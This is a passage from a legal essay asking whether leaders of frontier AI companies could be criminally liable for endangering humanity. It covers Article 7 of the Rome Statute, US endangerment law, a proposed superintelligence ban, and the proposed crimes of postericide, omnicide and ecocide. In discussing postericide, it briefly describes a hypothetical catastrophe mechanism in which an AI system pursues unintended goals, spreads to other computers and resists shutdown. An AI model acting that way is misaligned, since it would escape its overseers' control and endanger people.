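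The first step is the weak point. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and its status is also disputed. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, accepted only that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty in question. Enforcement is also weak, because the Human Rights Committee can criticize a government but cannot compel it, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

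Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to support a prosecution under Article 7. The duty falls on governments, and a government that breaches it must stop and make amends, but no individual is imprisoned for the breach. The introduction to the Elements requires conduct that general international law forbids. A state's failure to regulate might meet that requirement without making the company's own work unlawful.

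### National criminal law

Kayyem, who thinks prosecutors can already act under existing law, gave her September newsletter on the subject the title *They are titans. They may also be criminals.*

Such a prosecution might resemble one under American endangerment law. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have used as a pattern, makes it an offence to recklessly place another person in danger of death or serious injury. The prosecutor does not have to prove an attack, a policy or a wish to harm. This offence is much closer than a crime against humanity to what critics accuse the leaders in Case A of doing.

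The offence still has problems. Under the Code, a reckless person disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a trial would have to settle the dispute over whether AI's benefits and the presence of careless rivals justify it. The offence is only a misdemeanour, which seems far too light for endangering everyone alive. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general offence of this kind.

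Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an offence written specifically for AI development. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy such a system. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill on 3 September as a way to hold companies to their word, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said they would halt or pause development if it outran their safeguards.

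Lawmakers can revise a definition before anyone risks prison, as Sanders and Casar did within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. On one reading, that might already have included existing products. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. Judges interpreting Article 7 have no comparable chance to correct a definition before they apply it.

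Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they "recklessly" violate the law. A prosecutor would have to prove that they recklessly broke the ban or the pause, but not that they wanted or expected anybody to die, which is the difficulty that the charge faces in The Hague. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled, a kind of power that the Court lacks. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, another catastrophic technology that governments dealt with through a specific prohibition.

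The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, even though employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Tom's Guide describes it as still in committee, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if enacted, it could not punish earlier conduct, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

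### When the government backs the race

Supporters of the charge have a strong reply. National law works only if the government wants to apply it, and the government with authority over most of the leading companies supports them. On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly, speaking of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). A year earlier, Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) had argued that American policy was increasing the danger by setting off a nationalistic competition and deliberately undermining regulation at home and abroad. A state that promotes the conduct is unlikely to prosecute the people who carry it out.

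The reply uses the same history as the restrictive view. The Allies wrote crimes against humanity into the Charter because German law would never have punished what the German government had ordered. Complementarity follows the same reasoning by letting the Court step in when a state is unwilling to act.

Yet the reply is weakest for American developers, where it is most needed, because the Court usually cannot try Americans for what they do at home. Prosecution would mainly threaten people working in member states, and companies could respond by moving the work outside the Court's jurisdiction.

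A government that encourages a dangerous industry is also different from one that attacks its people. Governments have promoted nuclear power, leaded petrol and coal, sometimes long after they knew of the dangers, and voters and courts have had to fight them over it. Luban's theory would count such a policy as a crime against humanity only if the government were using the danger against a population. An official who sincerely believes that the country will be safer if it builds superintelligence first may be disastrously wrong without persecuting anyone.

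A state's unwillingness to prosecute only allows the Court to hear a case. The prosecutor must still show that the conduct is one of the crimes in the Statute, and a government's refusal to punish something does not make it a crime against humanity.

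## The argument for a new crime of endangering humanity

A lawyer may accept that Article 7 does not cover the leaders in Case A and still think that they deserve punishment. States would then need to write a new crime that covers conduct like theirs. Governments rather than judges would choose the wording, and developers would have fair warning. The drafters could also leave out Article 7's requirements of an attack on civilians and a policy behind it.

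Scholars began designing such crimes long before the current alarm about AI, mostly with nuclear war and climate change in mind. Jodoin (2010), in *Crimes against Future Generations*, argued that international criminal law does not clearly or directly protect people yet to be born. He proposed criminalizing conduct that gravely damages the long-term health, safety or means of survival of groups of people. Three other proposals bear more closely on the charge against AI developers: postericide, which covers reckless as well as deliberate endangerment of humanity; omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity; and ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment. Of these, only ecocide has come before the Court's member states.

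### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon defines postericide in *Endangering Humanity* (2017) as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Conduct is "fit to" do this if it is of a kind that could cause near extinction, whether or not it does.

McKinnon defines near extinction by what is happening to the population, not by its size. A small population might be quite safe if a benign AI managed its reproduction, while billions of people would be near extinction if a physics experiment were about to create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process that can quickly deplete the world's population or kill everybody. Conduct is postericidal if it creates such a mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

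She lists AI as a possible source of danger under "technological catastrophe", beside nanotechnology, synthetic biology and accidents in particle physics, but says little more about it. She contrasts these with environmental catastrophes such as global warming and nuclear winter, where scientists know from theory or evidence how the disaster would unfold. She admits that there is far less theory or evidence for the technological dangers.

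Both of McKinnon's examples concern the climate. In one, a narcissistic American president abandons the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. The other is closer to the AI industry. A fossil fuel company quietly funds research into cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and gaps in national and international regulation leave the work uncovered. By 2100, desperate governments pay the company to start spraying. This works for decades, until a financial crash ruins the company and the spraying stops abruptly. Because emissions have barely fallen, temperatures shoot up. Nobody in this story wants a catastrophe, and the technology does real good at first. McKinnon does not claim that either example meets every condition of the crime, only that someone could commit it in such settings.

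### The comparison with drunk driving

A prosecutor in a drunk-driving case has to show that the driver was over the limit, but not that this particular driver was likely to hit anyone. Lawmakers set the limit by looking at how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels cause deaths and deciding how much risk is acceptable. They punish the type of conduct, whether or not it causes harm in a particular case.

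McKinnon wants postericide to work the same way. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused's conduct was of the forbidden type, but not that anybody died. She writes that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. She overlooks the war crime of biological experiments, but that offence protects an identifiable victim, and nothing in the Statute covers a danger to everyone.

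Drunk driving is only a loose comparison. Blood alcohol is a measurable stand-in for danger, so a court does not have to decide how dangerous a given driver was. "Creating an extinction mechanism" describes the danger itself, and a court would have to decide whether it existed. Drunk-driving limits are also based on records of many thousands of crashes. Lawmakers could never have such records of AI programmes ending civilization, so they would have to rely on theory, expert judgement and smaller failures such as the break-ins in Case B.

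She does have an answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate the odds. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that above some minimum level people should ignore the exact probability if three conditions hold:

- the possible losses are massive;
- the losses are significantly likely, because the mechanism that would cause them is well understood and the conditions for it are building up;
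- preventing them would not cost too much, given the size of the losses and the other demands on people's resources.

A court could then convict without choosing between an expert who puts the danger at 2% and another who puts it at 20%, but it would still have to find that the mechanism is well understood.

The mental element is intention or recklessness. Drawing on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, McKinnon says that people who act in order to impose a danger attack their victims, while reckless people endanger them by imposing a danger they know is impermissible, despite knowing the reasons against it. She expects that only groups such as multinational companies or states could act on this scale, so courts would need principles for attributing the group's conduct to individuals, as they already do in most international trials.

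### Why she grounds the wrong in human security

McKinnon does not rely on the obvious explanation of why it is wrong to risk extinction, which is that extinction would be terrible. Philosophers have given several reasons why it would be. Derek Parfit pointed to all the future experience and knowledge that would be lost. Samuel Scheffler argued that people's projects would lose much of their point if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths. McKinnon thinks some of these explanations may be true, but she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect the progress of knowledge or the conditions for valuing things.

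She turns instead to the people living through a near extinction, who would lose their human security. The United Nations Development Programme described this in 1994 as safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression. She says security also depends on what people can expect in the future, because freedom from violence today is worth little to those who cannot expect it for most of the rest of their lives. Conduct that makes the future radically unsafe therefore harms people already alive, as well as those who come later.

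Treating insecurity as the wrong fills a gap in the argument from Article 7. A charge based on fear requires victims who know about the danger and suffer severely from that knowledge. A family living below a cracked dam is insecure even if they don't know about the crack. If insecurity is the wrong, a chief executive gains no advantage by hiding a danger, and a prosecutor does not need medical evidence of distress.

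She avoids calling security an individual right because of what that would imply if most people freely decided not to have children. Humanity would be near extinction within a century, so those people would seem to have violated the right, and even to have had a duty to procreate. She instead treats security as a public good, like clean air, that people depend on to enjoy their rights. This makes the wrong less familiar to criminal lawyers, because existing international crimes punish people for destroying someone's security, while postericide would punish them for weakening everyone's.

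### May's requirement that victims belong to a group

The theory in the philosopher Larry May's *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005) would exclude postericide. He sets two conditions for outsiders to override a state's sovereignty to punish a crime. The state must have failed to protect its members' physical security or subsistence. The crime must also harm humanity as a whole, which happens when a state or similar body attacks people for their "non-individualised characteristics", such as ethnicity, and not for anything particular to them.

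May compares humanity to a club. Harm to members can damage the club's reputation or even threaten its existence, so the club has an interest in their safety. An attack on a person as a member of a smaller group treats that person as interchangeable with its other members, and May thinks this denial of individuality turns a wrong to one person into a wrong to humankind.

A danger of extinction meets the security condition. It doesn't meet the group condition, because it threatens people as human beings, whatever their religion or nationality. It is strange that a massacre of one minority would count as harm to humanity while a threat to every human being would not. May does allow exceptions, such as the bombing of Hiroshima.

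McKinnon replies that the group requirement is the weakest part of May's theory and that he should drop it. May says that an attack denies people's individuality when it targets them for qualities they could not have chosen. But nobody chooses to have their basic rights violated, so every such violation puts its victim into an unchosen group, the group of victims. McKinnon also cites the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who argue that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims without harming humanity itself. Altman and Wellman justify outside intervention by comparing states to parents. They argue that outsiders may step in when a state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights, just as they may when parents fail their children badly enough.

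McKinnon's reply succeeds against May, but it doesn't separate international crimes from ordinary ones. If every violation denies the victim's individuality, then so does a single murder. For Altman and Wellman, the difference is mainly scale. A threat to everybody has the scale, but their test concerns violations of rights, and a danger only makes rights insecure. Anyone who thinks that a person's right to life remains intact until somebody kills them will not accept McKinnon's extension of the test to threats. May's requirement matters less in law, because the Rome Statute demands a discriminatory motive only for persecution.

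She finds further support in Duff's view that a criminal trial calls wrongdoers to answer to their own community. At the international level that community is humanity, and she argues that it can include future people, to whom the living would be answerable. She mentions Luban's theory only in a footnote, without discussing it. His theory would have been a harder test for her argument. For Luban, a crime against humanity consists of an organized power turning on people under its control, and a company that endangers the whole world, including its own staff, has not done that.

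### Omnicide

The word "omnicide", meaning the killing of everyone, comes from Cold War debates about nuclear weapons. Émile Torres, the philosopher who would put AI chief executives on trial, has proposed making it an international crime, defined as the intentional destruction of humanity. In *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, Torres argues that omnicide is distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity and needs its own convention. Torres considers this urgent because new technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses could allow many states and many private actors to each end the human race alone.

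A completed omnicide would leave no court to try it, so the crime could matter only for attempts and preparation. It would fit a doomsday cult that was engineering a pathogen, or a government that threatened to kill everybody if it lost a war, but not people who build something for profit or prestige and hope it turns out well. The crime Torres proposes would therefore miss the executives whom Torres wants to see prosecuted. A reckless version of omnicide, comparable to manslaughter in national law, would cover much of the same conduct as postericide.

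### Ecocide

Ecocide has the longest history of the three. During the Vietnam War the United States sprayed Agent Orange and other herbicides over millions of acres, and in 1973 the lawyer Richard Falk proposed a convention against ecocide. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch attacks that cause severe environmental damage, but only in international armed conflicts. Campaigners wanted a crime that covered peacetime, and in 2021 twelve lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation drafted one.

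Their definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by a person who knows of a "substantial likelihood" that the acts will severely harm the environment, and that the harm will spread widely, last a long time or both. The damage does not have to occur, and the drafters' commentary describes ecocide as a crime of endangerment. If executives knowingly had toxic waste stored behind a wall that was likely to burst and release it into a river system, a prosecutor could bring charges before the wall burst.

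The drafters also lowered the mental standard. The Court generally requires the accused to have been virtually certain that the crime would follow, which would exclude almost everyone who damages nature in pursuit of something else. The drafters required only a substantial likelihood. An act that breaks no existing law must also be "wanton", meaning that the accused recklessly disregarded damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, regards this standard as a compromise between intent and strict liability, under which a person is guilty whatever they knew. Some earlier drafts proposed strict liability, but she finds it hard to justify in a system that carries such heavy stigma and penalties.

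Prosecutors of a new crime would not have to prove an attack on civilians or a policy. Killean considers this a main advantage of making ecocide a separate crime, because it would not have to meet the special requirements of the four existing crimes. Mackintosh (2021), deputy co-chair of the panel, adds in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that conduct in one country can damage the environment for people across the globe, which she takes as a reason for courts everywhere to have jurisdiction. The same argument could apply to a dangerous AI system.

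### Whether the definition is too vague

ICC Forum's *Why the IEPs Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work*, a comment on the panel's text, gives the fullest version of the objection that the drafters left almost every important word open to interpretation. It tests the definition on the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos, which opened in 2010 and provided 42% of the country's generating capacity. The dam also displaced more than six thousand indigenous people, flooded forests and disrupted fish migration.

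On these facts, a prosecutor could argue either that each term applies or that it does not. Damage is "severe" if it involves "very serious" changes to any element of the environment, but scientists, judges and villagers might disagree about which changes are very serious. It is "widespread" if it extends beyond "a limited geographic area", but the definition does not specify how large a limited area can be. It is "long-term" if nature cannot repair it within a "reasonable period of time", although fish may recover in years and a forest in decades. "Wanton" is the most troublesome term, because a government that wants the electricity and a family losing its land will weigh the benefits differently, and the definition does not settle whose weighing counts.

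The ICC Forum contributor concludes that vague terms would lead to acquittals under Article 22 and would leave prosecutors free to choose their targets. The Court already has a reputation for prosecuting mostly Africans. Countries that are still building dams and mines could face more scrutiny than those that finished building theirs long ago. Several former Soviet republics have had ecocide in their national codes with similarly open wording, and there appear to be no reported convictions.

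The panel deliberately left the terms open because it feared that a list of forbidden acts would leave things out and imply that anything unlisted was permissible. Critics had also found earlier numerical thresholds too rigid as the science advanced. A 1976 treaty against manipulating the environment as a weapon had treated several hundred square kilometres as widespread and a few months as long-lasting, while a 1977 protocol on the laws of war required thousands of square kilometres and decades.

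The drafters could also point out that the Statute already requires judges to weigh environmental damage against military advantage. Their critic answers that lawyers have long experience assessing military advantage, and that a single attack is easier to judge than a country's economic development.

Killean accepts part of the criticism but still argues for the new crime. She would combine a general definition with examples and a residual category for new kinds of harm, much as Article 7 does. She would replace "clearly excessive" with a less demanding test, such as the "unjustified risk" standard in some national laws, and would consider forbidding the worst damage whatever the benefits. These changes would give judges more guidance, but judges would still have to decide when a risk is unjustified.

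### Where ecocide stands in 2026

Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu formally proposed ecocide to the Court as a new crime on 9 September 2024, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Ecocide as the Fifth International Crime* (2025). It has not become law there, and *The fifth international crime?* (Calzolari, April 2026) still describes it as not recognised as a separate international offence. Adopting the amendment would require consensus among the member states or, failing that, a two-thirds vote. The Court could not then apply the new crime to acts committed by the nationals, or on the territory, of a member that had not ratified the amendment.

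Some lawyers would rather expand crimes against humanity than create a fifth crime. *Environmental Destruction as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025), by a study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), proposes doing this by revising the definition in the draft treaty on those crimes. A similar addition for endangering humanity would be easier to explain to governments that already accept Article 7. But the definition's other requirements would still apply, so Case A would still need an attack and a policy.

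### The proposals and Case A

The table compares the three proposals with the existing category of other inhumane acts.

| Crime | Harm needed | Mental state | Policy needed | People in private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other inhumane acts, Article 7(1)(k) | Great suffering or serious injury | Intent and knowledge, including knowledge of the attack | Yes | Covered if they take part in an attack that a State's or organization's policy lies behind |
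| Postericide | None; the conduct must be of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism | Intent or recklessness | No, though McKinnon expects the conduct to be systematic | Covered |
| Omnicide | Destruction of humanity, so in practice an attempt | Intent | None in the definition | Covered |
| Ecocide | None; damage to the environment must be substantially likely | Knowledge of that likelihood, plus reckless disregard if the act is otherwise lawful | No | Covered |

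The last column concerns individuals because the Court would still be unable to try a company. Killean worries that the businesses that profit most would escape accountability, since boards and committees spread responsibility for decisions across many people. Trying one executive might even help the company by suggesting that the executive alone was to blame.

Omnicide gives the easiest answer in Case A, because the leaders do not intend to destroy anyone and are not guilty.

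They are probably not guilty of ecocide either, though for a different reason. The crime does not require the disaster to have happened, but the danger must be to the environment. The panel's definition, reproduced in the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide*, covers the Earth, including its living things, ice, land, water and air, as well as outer space. A prosecutor could argue that people are part of the biosphere, but the accused would get the benefit of any ambiguity in the definition. Emissions from the company's data centres might fit the definition better, but that would be a different charge from endangering humanity.

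If drafters kept the structure of ecocide but replaced environmental damage with mass death, most of the vagueness that arises in the dam case would disappear. The death of everyone is severe, widespread and long-term on any reading, and it clearly exceeds almost any social or economic benefit. The dispute would instead be over "substantial likelihood". A prosecutor would call the 25% estimate that Torres attributes to Amodei substantial. But a chief executive who sincerely believed the chance was one in a thousand would probably escape conviction. One who could show large spending on safety research might also escape it by denying any "disregard" for the danger.

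Postericide comes closest to the conduct in Case A, but its fit is weak on two points, the mechanism and the mental state. Shue's conditions require the mechanism to be well understood, and McKinnon acknowledges that scientists have much less evidence about how an AI catastrophe would unfold than about how a climate catastrophe would. Critics can describe a mechanism in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, spreads to other computers and resists being shut down. The incidents of 2026 make the early stages more credible, but experts still dispute how such a system would go on to kill most of humanity. A leader's public warning proves what the leader believed, but it does not prove that the mechanism exists.

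On her definition, a reckless person is aware that the danger is impermissible. Developers who point to less careful rivals say that going ahead is the responsible choice. If they believe this, they are not reckless in her sense, even if the argument is bad. Drafters could close this gap by letting the court decide whether the risk was justified, regardless of what the accused believed. Judges would then have to rule on the central question of AI policy in a trial that could send a chief executive to prison.

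A definition closer to real drunk-driving law would avoid much of this. Governments could first agree on a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model without a licence, and then make it a crime for a company's leaders to knowingly exceed it. This would fit the "unlawful" half of the ecocide definition, under which the prosecutor does not have to weigh costs against benefits. But it depends on the kind of AI treaty that Pearce wants, and it would not cover anyone who trained a dangerous system before the limit existed.

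McKinnon herself leaves open whether states should enact postericide, even if the moral case succeeds. International criminal law is fragile, and a crime aimed at very rich and powerful people might weaken it further. Those people might also go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, which could increase the danger. AI companies would have a good deal to hide, because much of what outsiders know about the risks comes from the companies' own warnings and accident reports. A defence lawyer would advise them to stop publishing both.

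## Whether creating a risk can be an inhumane act

States need a new crime to deal with Case A only if "other inhumane acts" does not cover it. Whether it does depends on how judges read three parts of the definition: the harm inflicted, the act's similarity to the listed acts, and the accused's intent.

### Harm that somebody has suffered

The verb "inflicted" fits a rule older than the Court. In 1996 the UN's International Law Commission wrote that an inhumane act "must in fact cause injury to a human being". The Yugoslavia tribunal applied this rule in its first trial, of Duško Tadić. According to Case Matrix Network, an online digest of international criminal law, the judges in the later trial of the commander Tihomir Blaškić required that the victim had suffered serious bodily or mental harm from an act of the accused or his subordinate.

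In 1999, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) ruled in the case of Clément Kayishema, the prefect of Kibuye, and Obed Ruzindana, a businessman, who were tried for massacres of Tutsi civilians. It held that the prosecutor must prove a "nexus" between the inhumane act and the victim's suffering, meaning that the act caused the suffering. The judges convicted both men of genocide but acquitted them of other inhumane acts, and Case Matrix Network quotes their warning that prosecutors should not use the category as a "catch-all".

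The judgment comes closest to Case A in its discussion of extermination. The ICTR accepted recklessness and even gross negligence for that crime, a much lower mental standard than the Rome Statute's. It also held that planning a mass killing could amount to extermination, and one of its examples is a person who introduces a deadly virus into a population and prevents medical care. But people die in that example, and the tribunal held that a planner is guilty only if the prosecutor links the planning to actual killing. Even under the ICTR's lower mental standard, the head of a laboratory whose virus never escaped would not have committed extermination, however careless the laboratory was.

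The older tribunals had a rule that would help the critics. In 2016, the judges who convicted Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, accepted a "serious attack on human dignity" as an alternative to suffering or injury. A critic could argue that risking people's lives without their consent attacks their dignity, even if they never suffer or learn of the risk. But Article 7(1)(k) omits this alternative and covers only great suffering and serious injury.

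### What judges have treated as similar acts

A prosecutor who proves serious suffering must still show that the act that caused it is similar to the listed acts in nature and gravity. The tribunals judged this case by case. In the trial of Mitar Vasiljević, a Bosnian Serb, the judges said they would consider what the accused did and in what context, the victim's age, sex and health, and the physical, mental and moral effects on the victim. Judges have classed beatings, mutilation, the forcible transfer of civilians and brutal prison conditions as inhumane acts. An inhumane act need not cause physical injury. The ICTR convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor, of inhumane acts that included forcing women to undress and do exercises naked in public.

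The International Criminal Court accepted forced marriage as an inhumane act in Ongwen's case, which shows how far the category can extend. Its *Trial Judgment* (2021) counts the use of civilians as "so-called 'wives'" among the acts that made up his rebel army's attack. The judges found that rape and enslavement did not fully describe the wrong of forced marriage. The fighters had imposed the status of wife on their captives, with its duties and its demand for exclusivity, and the stigma could follow a woman home after she escaped. Much of this harm is social and psychological, which supports extending the category to mental injury. Still, forced marriage was easy to compare to sexual slavery, which Article 7 lists.

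The Kenyan case is the best precedent for a charge based on mental suffering alone. In January 2008, during the violence that followed a disputed election, attackers in the town of Naivasha killed and mutilated people in front of their families. The prosecutor charged Uhuru Kenyatta, who later became president, and two other men. Case Matrix Network quotes a witness who had met a boy at the police station. The boy "wouldn't even laugh" and said that attackers had cut off his father's head. Another witness said that a five-year-old had "gone mad" after seeing his father killed. In January 2012 the pretrial judges found that such killings had caused the relatives serious mental suffering and were comparable to other crimes against humanity.

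The decision is a limited precedent. The judges were deciding only whether there was enough evidence for a trial, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the prosecutor later withdrew the charges, so no trial judge ever ruled on the point. The facts also differ from Case A, because the relatives suffered from murders they had seen, while people in Case A suffer from the thought of deaths that may never happen.

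### Whether fear of extinction is a serious mental injury

Fear of death can be a grave injury. Most lawyers would call it torture for a guard to hold an unloaded pistol to a prisoner's head and pull the trigger, even without physically hurting him. The judges who tried Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison for non-Serbs in the Bosnian town of Foča, found that the law does not require the suffering to be permanent.

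The judges in Kayishema also rejected the defence's argument that the accused must have dealt with the victim directly. They had no doubt that a person could suffer serious mental harm from watching what someone did to others, especially family or friends. On this reasoning, a chief executive could not escape the charge merely because he had never met the people he frightened.

The prosecutor would have to prove how badly particular people suffer, because the tribunals' approach depends on each victim's circumstances. A court would not consider the unease many people feel about AI to be great suffering. But a few people may be unable to sleep, work or consider having children. If a psychiatrist testified that the cause was a settled belief that AI will soon kill their families, a judge could reasonably find serious injury to mental health.

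Causation is harder to establish. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the post had more than 70 million views. Suppose it triggered a severe anxiety disorder in one reader. If the warning was true, Coxon is hardly to blame, any more than a neighbour who shouts that a house is on fire. A court could therefore attribute the reader's fear to the people who created the danger.

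The prosecution would then have to trace the fear to the accused. Several companies are developing frontier AI, and if one of them closed tomorrow, the reader would probably be just as afraid. The prosecutor could answer that people who each contribute to a harm can share responsibility for it. That argument is stronger when several men beat a victim together than when the accused are executives of competing companies and the reader could not say which company he fears.

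The leaders' knowledge may be easier to prove than it first appears. The judges in Kayishema held that an accused who does not know a relative is watching is not responsible for that relative's suffering. The heads of AI companies know the public is watching. When hundreds of millions of people have heard that a technology might kill them, some will almost certainly suffer severely.

The weakest point of a charge based on fear is the inhumane act. Under the Elements, the accused must inflict the suffering "by means of an inhumane act", so suffering alone does not make the act inhumane. Yet such a charge tends to treat building AI as inhumane because it frightens people. On that reasoning, a government that keeps nuclear weapons, a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and perhaps a television station that reports on either would be committing inhumane acts whenever enough people became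 seriously distressed. A prosecutor needs some other reason to compare AI development with murder, torture or enslavement. The obvious reason is the danger itself, but then the charge again depends on whether a danger can count as harm.

Article 7's definition of torture supports the same conclusion. It covers severe mental suffering, but only if the victim is in the custody or control of the accused, as the prisoner is in a mock execution. The public is not in an AI company's custody. In 2008 the pretrial judges in the Katanga case held that conduct falling under one of the listed acts cannot also be an "other" inhumane act. This does not rule out every charge of mental harm outside custody, as the case of the Kenyan relatives shows. But a prosecutor who used "other inhumane acts" to charge someone with frightening people at a distance would be getting around a limit that the drafters set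 for torture.

### War crimes that require only danger

McKinnon overlooked the war crime of biological experiments, for which danger to the victim is enough. Danger is also enough for the war crime of medical or scientific experiments on people in an enemy's power, which must have either caused death or seriously endangered the victim.

This wording already appeared in a working paper by the Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court (1999), the body that drew up the Elements. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(e)(xi)-2 Medical or scientific experiments* gives the same wording for civil wars.

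Several other war crimes are complete before anyone is hurt. An officer who orders that there be no survivors, in order to threaten the enemy, is guilty even if his soldiers spare everyone. The table below compares some of these crimes with other inhumane acts, using the definitions adopted by the International Criminal Court's member states.

| Crime | What must have happened | What the accused must have known or wanted |
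|---|---|---|
| Other inhumane acts | Somebody suffered greatly or was seriously injured | Meant to cause this or knew that it would follow |
| Biological experiments | The experiment seriously endangered somebody | Meant to create the danger or knew that it would follow |
| Attack causing excessive civilian harm | The accused launched an attack that would cause clearly excessive harm | Knew that it would |
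| Use of poison gas | The accused used a gas that ordinarily kills or seriously harms | Meant to use it and knew what it was |
| Misuse of a flag of truce | Somebody died or was seriously injured | Knew that this could happen |

The crime in the last row is the only one in the table for which the accused need only know that death "could" result, which is roughly the state of mind that critics attribute to AI executives. But it also requires that somebody died or was seriously injured. The crimes that don't require injury instead require either knowledge that harm would follow or a deliberate act against a person or with a forbidden weapon.

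The drafters may have left danger out of Article 7(1)(k) because they were copying from different sources, without ever deciding whether endangerment should count as a crime against humanity. They took much of the list of war crimes from older treaties, and its phrase about endangering health comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 7 descends from the Nuremberg Charter. Even so, if the drafters' intention is uncertain, Article 22 gives the accused the benefit of the doubt.

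Even if a judge accepted the experiments as a model, they would be a poor match for Case A, because the experiments' victims are particular people under a hostile power's control. The cases courts have tried also tend to involve actual harm. At the 1947 trial of Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, a Polish court heard of experiments that had caused permanent injuries and deaths, according to Case Matrix Network. No court appears to have convicted anyone where the only harm was danger.

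The law on human shields may be a better precedent for the critics. A commander who keeps civilians beside an ammunition store to deter an air strike is guilty even if no strike comes. The Karadžić judges said the prohibition does not depend on "actual harm or attack". The Yugoslavia tribunal had already treated the use of human shields as cruel treatment and, where the accused discriminated against the victims, as persecution. Persecution is a crime against humanity, so the tribunal has punished people under that heading for exposing civilians to danger. But the commander's plan works only if the civilians are in danger, whereas an AI company gains nothing from the danger it creates, and its leaders would remove it if they could do so without losing ground to competitors.

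The poison gas offence applies only to someone who uses the gas. A footnote in the Elements adds that the definition does not affect the international rules on the "development, production, stockpiling and use" of chemical weapons. Other treaties deal with those activities, and the Court cannot try a chemist merely for making a gas that nobody releases. Building a chemical weapon is not a crime under the Statute, so it would be surprising if the general words of Article 7(1)(k) made it a crime against humanity to build a dangerous AI system.

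McKinnon mentions torture as a partial precedent for crimes of endangerment because its definition concerns the conduct independently of the outcome. A torturer is indeed guilty even if the prisoner reveals nothing. But the torturer must have inflicted severe pain or suffering, so torture is not an example of a crime that requires only danger.

### Why Case A is not an attempt

Criminal law can also punish people before they do harm, by punishing attempts. Article 25(3)(f) covers a person who takes a "substantial step" that begins a crime, if the crime then fails because of "circumstances independent of the person's intentions". Training a frontier model is a substantial step, though not necessarily towards a crime, and it might seem that the leaders in Case A have begun a killing that luck has so far prevented.

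Attempt is hard to apply here because Article 25(3)(f) requires that the crime not occur "because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions". That describes a gunman who misses, but when an AI system turns out to be harmless, the leaders who built it have got the result they planned. In 2008 the pretrial judges in the Katanga case held that an attempt requires the same intent as the completed crime, so a prosecutor cannot use attempt to avoid proving intent.

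The same decision shows how closely the intent must match the charge. Some villagers had survived an attack in which the fighters meant to kill them, and the prosecutor charged their injuries as other inhumane acts. The judges refused to confirm the charge, reasoning that an intent to kill does not become an intent to injure merely because the victim survives. A prosecutor in Case A would face a similar obstacle if he tried to convict the leaders of causing anxiety by proving only that they knowingly risked mass death. He would need separate proof that they meant to cause the anxiety or knew it would follow.

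National laws differ on whether someone can attempt a crime recklessly. McKinnon notes that in the United Kingdom a man can be guilty of attempted rape if he is reckless about whether the victim consents. He still intends the sexual act and is reckless only about a surrounding fact, whereas the leaders in Case A do not intend the deaths. German law goes further and allows a conviction for attempted murder if the accused foresaw that the victim might die and accepted it. A German court could therefore at least consider whether a developer had accepted the possibility of catastrophe, but the International Criminal Court applies a stricter definition of intent.

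Attempt would fit a different case, in which a cult member trained a system in order to wipe out humanity and engineers shut it down just before he released it. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone died, but would still have to prove an attack and a policy behind it.

### What "intentionally" means

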